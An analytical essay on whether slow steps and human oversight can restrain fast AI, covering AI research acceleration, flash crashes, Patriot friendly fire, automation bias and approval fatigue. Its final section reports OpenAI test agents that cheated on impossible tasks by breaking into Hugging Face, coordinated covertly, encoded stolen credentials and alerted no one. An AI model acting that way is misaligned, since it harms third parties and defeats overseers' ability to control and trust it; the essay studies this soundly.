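Amdahl's law assumes that a faster worker goes through the same steps as a slower one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fast thinker would look for ways to use fewer steps. In the ten-year project, cutting the time spent on experiments from a year to a month would raise the overall speed-up from 9.9 to about 108.

Several ways have been suggested for a fast machine to avoid waiting for slow experiments. Existing data may already contain the answer, or a simulation may replace a test, as when AI systems learn to control robots without a real robot. A laboratory can run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time instead of one slow, reliable test. It can also test several things at once and have the machine separate their effects. A more speculative suggestion is to order a single bacterium that makes every drug to be tested and takes instructions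 by radio, so nobody has to carry them out by hand.

People already plan more carefully when testing is expensive. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and fix them later, but engineers who build space probes check everything beforehand and pack in as many instruments as they can. In the Human Genome Project, better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years, more than five times as fast as before. The whole project still took 13 years, two fewer than planned, so it is also evidence of how long a large experimental project can take when capable people are trying to hurry it.

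Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Einstein's general theory of relativity did not need the eclipse test of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They put the wait for the test at eight years, though Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. The example shows that a good theory can sometimes do without new data, but not how often, since physicists have also proposed elegant theories that turned out to be wrong.

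Some delays are hard to avoid. Researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a drug causes harm after five years, and recruiting more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. They can look for early signs in the blood instead, but a drug approved on that basis may harm people later.

Steps that are slow because a person performs them are easier to remove than physical delays, and companies that remove them gain a competitive advantage, as in Critch's production web. This weakens the argument that bottlenecks will keep us safe. The person whose approval delays the work is often the person who can refuse it, so removing the delay also removes that control.

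### Where the waits are longest

The table compares several kinds of work by the slowest step that nobody can leave out. The times are rough.

| Work | Slowest necessary step | Time it takes | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Computers exchanging messages | Thousandths of a second for a trade | Little left to gain |
| Software | Running and testing the program | Seconds to days, or months to train a large AI model | More or faster chips |
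| Persuasion | A person reading, thinking it over and acting | Minutes to months | Approaching many people at once |
| Laboratory biology | Cells growing | 20 minutes for a fast bacterium to divide, about a day for many human cells | Simulation, parallel tests |
| Factories | Making, delivering and installing equipment | Months to years | Robots that build other robots |

Persuasion depends more on how many people can be reached in a given time than on how quickly each one responds. A machine cannot make a hesitant voter decide any sooner, but it can talk to many voters at once. A thousand canvassers working eight hours a day would need about six weeks to hold a million 20-minute conversations, while a million copies of an AI model could hold them all in 20 minutes.

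Work in laboratories and factories gives people more warning, because construction is easy to see. However, physical delays slow the building of new things much more than the misuse of existing ones. A power station takes years to build, but someone with access to its control system may be able to disconnect it in seconds. A machine whose goal was to do damage could therefore work mostly in software and finance, where almost nothing would delay it.

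### Is AI development speeding up?

AI research is a good test of the bottleneck objection because it combines thinking with experiments. Researchers can have ideas and write code faster with AI, but they still have to wait for their experiments to run on computers. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

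Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

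By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

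METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI cannot yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover the part that matters most here. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.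 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

A twofold speed-up overall implies a much larger one for the researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and its training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
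2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so that work has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This brings the factor to about ten today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. On these figures the bottleneck is real, since researchers who work ten times faster only double the rate of progress. But Cotra's square-root model, unlike Amdahl's law, sets no limit on how much progress can speed up. In her model, if researchers worked 100 times faster, algorithms would at first improve ten times faster, and each further increase in the researchers' speed would still help.

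In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the result rules out the strongest form of the bottleneck objection, which holds that faster researchers would hardly help without more computing power. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and he thinks the evidence leaves open whether AI research will keep accelerating once it is fully automated.

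Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. Counting that computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the model he uses, ten times as much research work alone produces 3.5 times as much progress, but ten times as much if computing also grows tenfold. He infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentive to buy it, which is weaker evidence than a record of its purchases.

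nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast that year, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering, and nobody attributed that to AI assistants. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but believes AI is mainly responsible for the current pace. Readers can't verify this without the redacted evidence.

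The assessment also gives a small example of an institution struggling to keep up. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. On 10 November, the company announced that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

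### A century of progress in a decade

The research group Forethought makes a much larger forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

According to this argument, the amount of research that people do grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the amount that AI systems could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep buying more chips and using them more efficiently. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

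Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because later discoveries are harder and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, Forethought calculates that making a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people.

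*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow progress. To allow for them, it rounds the required increase in effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiplies it by ten. The conservative scenario still provides 1,000 times more effort than that. But the factor of ten is a guess, and extra thinking makes up for a slow experiment only if it can replace the experiment. If the experiment is necessary and takes five years, the extra effort doesn't help.

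Forethought's better reply is that slow fields don't have to hold up fast ones. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology could advance so quickly that average progress across fields still reached a century's worth, even if medicine and particle physics made none. This makes the forecast more plausible but changes what it means, because a hundred years of progress in mathematics with no new medicines would be very different from the progress of the last century.

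The forecast also implies that human slowness, which the bottleneck objection relies on, becomes the problem if technology speeds up and people do not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

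### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the spread of those products through society, which they call diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the adoption of that tool by most law firms.

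Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. In fields where mistakes endanger people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think test scores are a poor guide to usefulness, since a model may pass a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

The two sides have since disagreed more directly. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compared their view with *AI 2027* and explained why a middle ground is hard to find. They argue that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. For instance, few people foresaw the popularity of AI companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that AI's effects may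 well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

Recent evidence supports both. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers are adopting AI quickly, though revenue doesn't show whether they trust it with important decisions.

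On the other side, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Real work is messier than the tests, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

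| | Forethought | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Once AI can do most research | A century of technological progress within ten years | Better methods, which take decades to change important fields |
| Effect of slow steps | They hold back some fields but not the average | They set the pace wherever mistakes are costly |
| What would count against the forecast | Research effort soars and the pace of discovery barely changes | Hospitals and power companies hand critical decisions to AI within a few years |

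METR's result fits either forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that test scores are rising twice as fast, because they expect invention to move faster than diffusion. But as soon as a new model is ready, an AI company can use it to help develop the next one, without waiting for hospitals to approve it or law firms to adopt it. The delays that protect patients from a hasty switch to AI would therefore do little to slow the company's own research.

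## What has happened in markets and weapons that act faster than people?

Stock exchanges and missile defences had removed most of the delays caused by people long before today's AI systems existed. Their software was simple and had no aims of its own, so their accidents show the harm that speed can cause without superior intelligence or hostile intent.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their findings are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary.

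Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buyers' standing orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number using some manual orders and programs that took price into account.

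Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and buyers' standing orders fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, the exchange's operator, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second near the end.

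At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts a process when it crosses a set limit, stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price then rose by almost 4 per cent in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery, saying it gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official report also found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause.

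Trading in individual shares, however, got worse. Many firms had set their programs to pause after sharp price movements so that staff could check what was happening. The futures exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some firms then withdrew from the market altogether, and others traded by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. Some trades took place at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and shares changed hands for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000.

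Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), the crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

People still disagree about the cause. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, report that the data firm Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds. Nanex found that the fund's program had waited for buyers to accept its price and had made most of its sales after the market hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with that timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling while prices rose. The program could still have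 contributed to the crash, because it made those first sales when buyers were scarce.

In 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, over orders that he allegedly never meant to fulfil. The CFTC now alleged that he had "directly contributed" to the 2010 flash crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the trades in detail in *The Flash Crash*. They sided with the original findings and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Nautilus compares modern markets to a nuclear power station, whose parts are so closely connected that a fault in one quickly affects the others. If that is right, removing any one trigger would still leave the market vulnerable to others.

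### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A single firm can also lose control of its own program. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, which then accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a missed software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on.

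Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once that order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, without testing Power Peg again. So when the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending small orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, about 45 minutes later, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

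Knight's staff had warning of the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened. Staff could have fixed the fault at an ordinary human pace during that time, but after the open they had to find it while it was costing the firm money.

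Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not show the firm's limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

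A limit on the firm's total positions, enforced by the order system, would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, at about $148 million a minute, a $150 million limit would have taken effect in just over a minute. The SEC also found that having a second person check the update could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, and by July of that year its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

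### Price swings too short for people

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued in 2013 that events too fast for people were a regular feature of the market. According to the University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), they found 18,520 crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds in share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. Goldman Sachs shares, for example, fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008 and then immediately recovered.

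Johnson's team found that these events were far more common at durations too short for people to react. They assumed that people need at least about one second to respond to danger, and noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise he is in trouble. They concluded that below about one second, the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. The fastest programs have to be simple, so many of them may follow the same strategy and act as a crowd.

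Golub and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the study, blamed market rules instead. US rules protected only the best-priced orders on each exchange. A trader could use an "intermarket sweep order" to take those orders on every exchange and, at the same time, push a large order through worse and worse prices on one exchange, even if better prices remained elsewhere. Golub and colleagues linked 68 per cent of the 5,140 events they examined to such orders. But they had chosen the four most volatile months, and the order type doesn't show whether a person or a program decided to send it.

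Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that these events come from many programs reacting to each other. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60 per cent of events. An exchange's computers fill a large order in milliseconds whoever sends it, so an event can be very short without any such reaction.

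Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 such events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. A third of the 2021 events fell on one day, during a rush to buy back shares that traders had bet against. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, which suggests that orders had become scarce. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel their orders and leave gaps, so the next order to buy or sell moves the price sharply. People and programs can both do this. The researchers lacked full records of waiting orders, so they could not test this explanation directly.

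Johnson's claim about a separate world of interacting machines is therefore doubtful, but his point about response time holds. Nobody can step in during an event that lasts half a second, even if a person caused it. The effects can also outlast the event. Braun and colleagues followed prices for the next 100 trades and found that they recovered completely after fewer than 40 per cent of events.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

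The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. In automatic mode the operator is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a more crowded sky, but incoming ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step.

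During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. After the Tornado was hit, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, which prevented it from firing. Then electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

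An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. It also fired on friendly aircraft twice. Those aircraft flew 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so the error rate per flight was low, but the two shootings made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count. When real targets are so rare, friendly aircraft may account for a worrying share of even a very accurate automatic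 weapon's engagements.

Speed was only one of the causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, as it had in exercises, and batteries had poor links to other radars. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a more general explanation of military accidents, which is that developers hear from a system's users only when it is too late to change the design. Better displays and earlier testing could reduce such mistakes, but they would not give operators more time to respond to a ballistic missile.

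### Could there be a flash war?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, has warned of a "flash war", the military counterpart of a flash crash. It could start like the false alarm in Critch's story of two hostile countries. One side's system would respond to an attack that isn't happening, and the other side's system would retaliate before commanders learned of the error. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks people commonly expect from military AI.

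One of the 2003 incidents followed the first two steps of this sequence, although both sides were American. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed the system's radar. The exchange ended there, but had the two sides been enemies, the crew of the damaged battery would have had good reason to shoot back.

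*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to show how determined they were. Giving them more autonomy is dangerous because a side that hands decisions to machines also gives up time to change its mind. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals used in deterrence, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

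A wargame shows how people behave when they imagine such weapons, so its result makes unintended escalation plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. Physical delays would also slow a flash war, because a missile may take minutes to arrive, whereas the E-Mini lost 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. Attacks on computer networks have no such delay.

### What limited the damage in markets?

Trading losses in 2010 were large but brief because the exchanges could stop the market and cancel the worst trades, a combination that few other settings allow.

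| What helped in markets | In a war | With general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange can stop everyone at once | Each side can stop only its own weapons | A company can stop its own service, but not copies of a model that others run |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can bring back the dead | Staff can restore deleted files, but cannot make leaked secrets private again |
| Prices can wait while people check them | A side that waits may be hit first | An agent can wait for approval, unless its owner fears losing to a faster rival |
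| A price far from its level minutes earlier is an obvious error | A false alarm can look exactly like an attack | A harmful action may look like ordinary work |

The five-second pause in 2010 helped because it started automatically and applied to everyone, although it was too short for people to work out what had gone wrong. People then had until the evening to decide which trades to cancel. Without an automatic pause, someone would have had to notice the fall and agree to a halt while the price was dropping by more than a point every 50 milliseconds.

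Knight's staff, by contrast, could have disconnected their system at any time during those 45 minutes. A company whose AI agents malfunction could easily be in the same position, with a working off switch but no agreed rule for when to use it. The fault in Knight's system produced only one kind of harm, unwanted trades, which a single limit could have capped. An agent that can write software, send messages and spend money would need a separate limit for each, and some harms, such as a leaked password, have no obvious quantity to limit.

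A halt that applies to everyone is the hardest condition to meet in war. The share-trading firms that paused separately in 2010 mostly risked losing business, though their withdrawal made the crash worse. An army that paused alone could lose its weapons or soldiers, so it would have reason to keep going even if its commanders suspected a false alarm.

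## How well do people supervise fast AI agents?

The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were watching their systems and had the power to stop them. Psychologists had studied this kind of supervision for decades and found that people do it badly even when the machine is not especially fast.

### Why watching is hard

The classic account of supervising automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied people running industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even keen operators cannot focus for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. They also get worse at taking over, because they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues describe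 the result as an operator who is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Bainbridge also saw that speed makes checking harder. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People also need time to prepare before they take over, and she described operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

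Self-driving cars that hand control back to a person raise the same difficulty. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour in non-urgent conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who had been busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, most of which tested urgent situations, people responded in about three seconds on average. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that after taking back control, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily again.

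These drivers had an easier job than someone supervising an AI agent. They could see the road and already knew how to drive. A person who takes over from an agent partway through a long task first has to find out what it has done.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two times in three, although the gauges contradicted it. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid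 probably made the difference, though trained pilots might respond differently.

Loss of skill takes longer to show. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Because the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, some other change at the clinics, such as in workload, may have caused the decline. If the AI was the cause, the decline happened within months.

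### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known figure for how long people spend checking a machine's suggestions comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the article, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

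The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's account of their own routine, not a measured average. If it is roughly right, a person was in the loop for every strike but could catch only the most obvious mistakes.

The pressure in this account came from the number of targets, not from the speed of any one event. A Patriot crew has to respond to an incoming missile within seconds, but officers can take longer to review a list of names. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take 18 people a year of full-time work.

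### Approving what an agent does

People who use AI agents at work also approve things in quick succession, usually with far less at stake. Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, point out that users are supposed to judge whether each step is safe while also trying to get something done. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and a developer approves 50 a day. On average, she will see a dangerous request every ten working days, after getting used to clicking "yes" on hundreds of harmless ones.

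Reading more carefully is difficult because an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than a person can properly review them, and some of this changes or disappears as the agent works. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which later models are trained on feedback from people who were no longer paying attention.

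The central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", fits the older research well, but there is still little direct evidence about agents. Much of it comes from users' own reports or from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The claim that agents get ahead of their reviewers is easier to accept, because a backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people can review it.

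*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, examines large numbers of agents working together. Besides oversight saturation, it warns that messages between agents may drift beyond what people can understand. It also explains that the ability to intervene depends on who runs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system has authority over all of them, but when agents from several organisations interact, each organisation controls only its own. On the open internet, no central authority governs them.

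All of these problems arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the attack, but it could only lock the agents out. OpenAI, which could have stopped them, did not know about the attack.

### The agents' timetable

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended them to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

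The times below come from METR's account, OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's forensic account, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The last column shows the time since the first message on the agents' main message board.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents make contact on an earlier, smaller board | |
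| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board | 0 |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 hours |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages | 6 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | 2 days 6 hours |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 2 days 17 hours |
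| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | 4 days 15 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI | 10 days 13 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test | 10 days 19 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | Over 11 days |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

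None of the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a person. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI. Some agents refused to join in, and others asked each other what was allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

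### How long did it last, and how fast was it?

Published accounts give several durations for the attack because they measure different periods. OpenAI's agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the forensic account quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That matches the 58 hours between the first data they obtained and their last recorded action. The same account covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, because it starts on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing on other companies' systems. The agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and they went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

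The count of 17,600 actions covers four and a half days, an average of one action every 22 seconds. Dividing it by two and a half days would give one every 12 seconds, which is wrong because the count covers a longer period. On 11 July, the busiest day, the forensic team recovered 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds.

A person who spent a minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need about 290 hours. Keeping up with the actions as they happened would have taken three people reading around the clock, and the busiest day would have taken 16 people working eight-hour shifts. A large company could find 16 people, but they would have needed to know which actions to look at. The 17,600 were only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the logs, out of everything that tens of thousands of agents were doing.

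A minute might also have been too short. The first message on the main board, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", was a request for help with an impossible task. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, though METR had thought they would struggle without more context. This may be because they were copies of the same model doing similar work, an advantage people did not have. In Hugging Face's logs, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, because the agents had encoded the rest.

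### Too fast to follow, or was nobody looking?

The argument that speed mattered is that the agents organised quickly and people reacted slowly. In its first three hours the main board received a message every nine seconds. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on one. This was a Saturday night. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intrusion spread over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

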